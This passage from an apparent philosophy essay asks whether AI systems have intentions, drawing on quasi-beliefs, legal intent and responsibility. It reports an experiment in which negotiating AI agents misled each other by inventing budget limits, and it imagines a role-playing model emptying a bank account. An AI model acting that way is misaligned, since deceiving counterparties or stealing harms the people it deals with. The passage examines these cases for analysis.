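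The prefix "quasi-" also leaves open how the system works inside. Chalmers says that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain layout and quasi-desires to get round it. Block's machine would have the quasi-intentions of a witty conversationalist. A functional analogue of an intention is harder to have, because it requires an internal state that does at least some of what an intention does. If we know only that the parcel robot has a quasi-intention to go east, we don't know whether it contains an entry that we could change to send it west.

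Congdon finds Chalmers's terms useful, but objects that we eventually have to find out whether a system has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. He points out that a user can ask a language model to play a villain, which instantly reverses its apparent beliefs. In his view, we are then describing a prediction that depends heavily on context rather than a psychological state.

An actor who announces on stage that she will poison the king intends to perform the play, and we don't think the line changes her aims. Likewise, when a model plays a villain, an appropriate scheme of interpretation could attribute the murder plan to the character and say that the model has only a quasi-intention to do what the user asked. But this interpretation has to predict what the model will do. If a model playing a villain had access to someone's bank account and emptied it, the interpretation that it was only acting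 would have failed to predict the theft.

### Prediction, law and blame

How much we need to know about an agent's intentions depends on how we will use the answer. Someone who wants to get out of the parcel robot's way in a corridor needs to know only its quasi-intention. Someone who depends on an agent to remind her about the rent also needs to know whether one of its states plays the role of an intention, because its promise may be empty. She doesn't need to know whether the agent is conscious.

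Courts sometimes attribute an intention without requiring even a state that plays the role of one. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never been a simple report on what is in someone's mind. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and behaviour had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. American statutes also recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without a human checking them at the time. The decision to use the program supplies the necessary intent.

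Other areas of law have different standards. In tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, indirect intent like Strategic Bomber's can be enough. Courts also convict corporations of crimes by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company.

Gervais and Nay call this a functional understanding of intent, by which they mean what the concept of intent does for the law. Functionalism is a different view, about what a state does in an agent. A court may have excellent reasons to treat a program's offer as intentional even if no state of the program plays the role of an intention, so its ruling would not be evidence that the program intends anything.

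They also report two experiments on behaviour that courts treat as a sign of purpose. In the first, an agent had to build a working server despite missing software, permission errors and corrupted files produced by the researchers' set-up. It almost never just repeated a failed command, and in 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. This doesn't rule out occasional switching, since an agent with a true switching rate of 5% would have about an 8% chance of never switching in 50 trials (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments with little human guidance, which is a reason to repeat them independently. Persistence is also better evidence of an aim than of a commitment, since the recalculator persists too.

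In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They regularly misled each other, for example by inventing limits on their budgets, although nobody had told them to. Gervais and Nay think a firm that gives an agent such a broad task should generally be held responsible for what the agent says. Holding the firm responsible doesn't require deciding whether the agent really intended to deceive anyone.

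Criminal punishment requires more than a state that plays the role of an intention. Gervais and Nay advise against attributing criminal intent to AI systems, because punishment presupposes someone whom we can blame and sanction in a morally meaningful way. They prefer to ask whether the people who released the system consciously disregarded a serious risk. An AI system could still act on purpose, just as a three-year-old can break a vase on purpose without being a fit subject for punishment. List similarly holds that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought, which animals probably lack although they make choices.

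What we owe to a machine may depend on whether it can suffer. Anderson ends by granting, for the sake of argument, that functionalism is true and that Robby has genuine intentions without being conscious. John must still choose between installing the translation devices, which will frustrate those intentions, and letting the 25 relatives he supports become homeless. Anderson expects that we would treat Robby more like a thermostat than like a person, because frustrating its intentions wouldn't make it suffer. A functionalist can agree with him about how to treat Robby and still believe that Robby intended to find C1.
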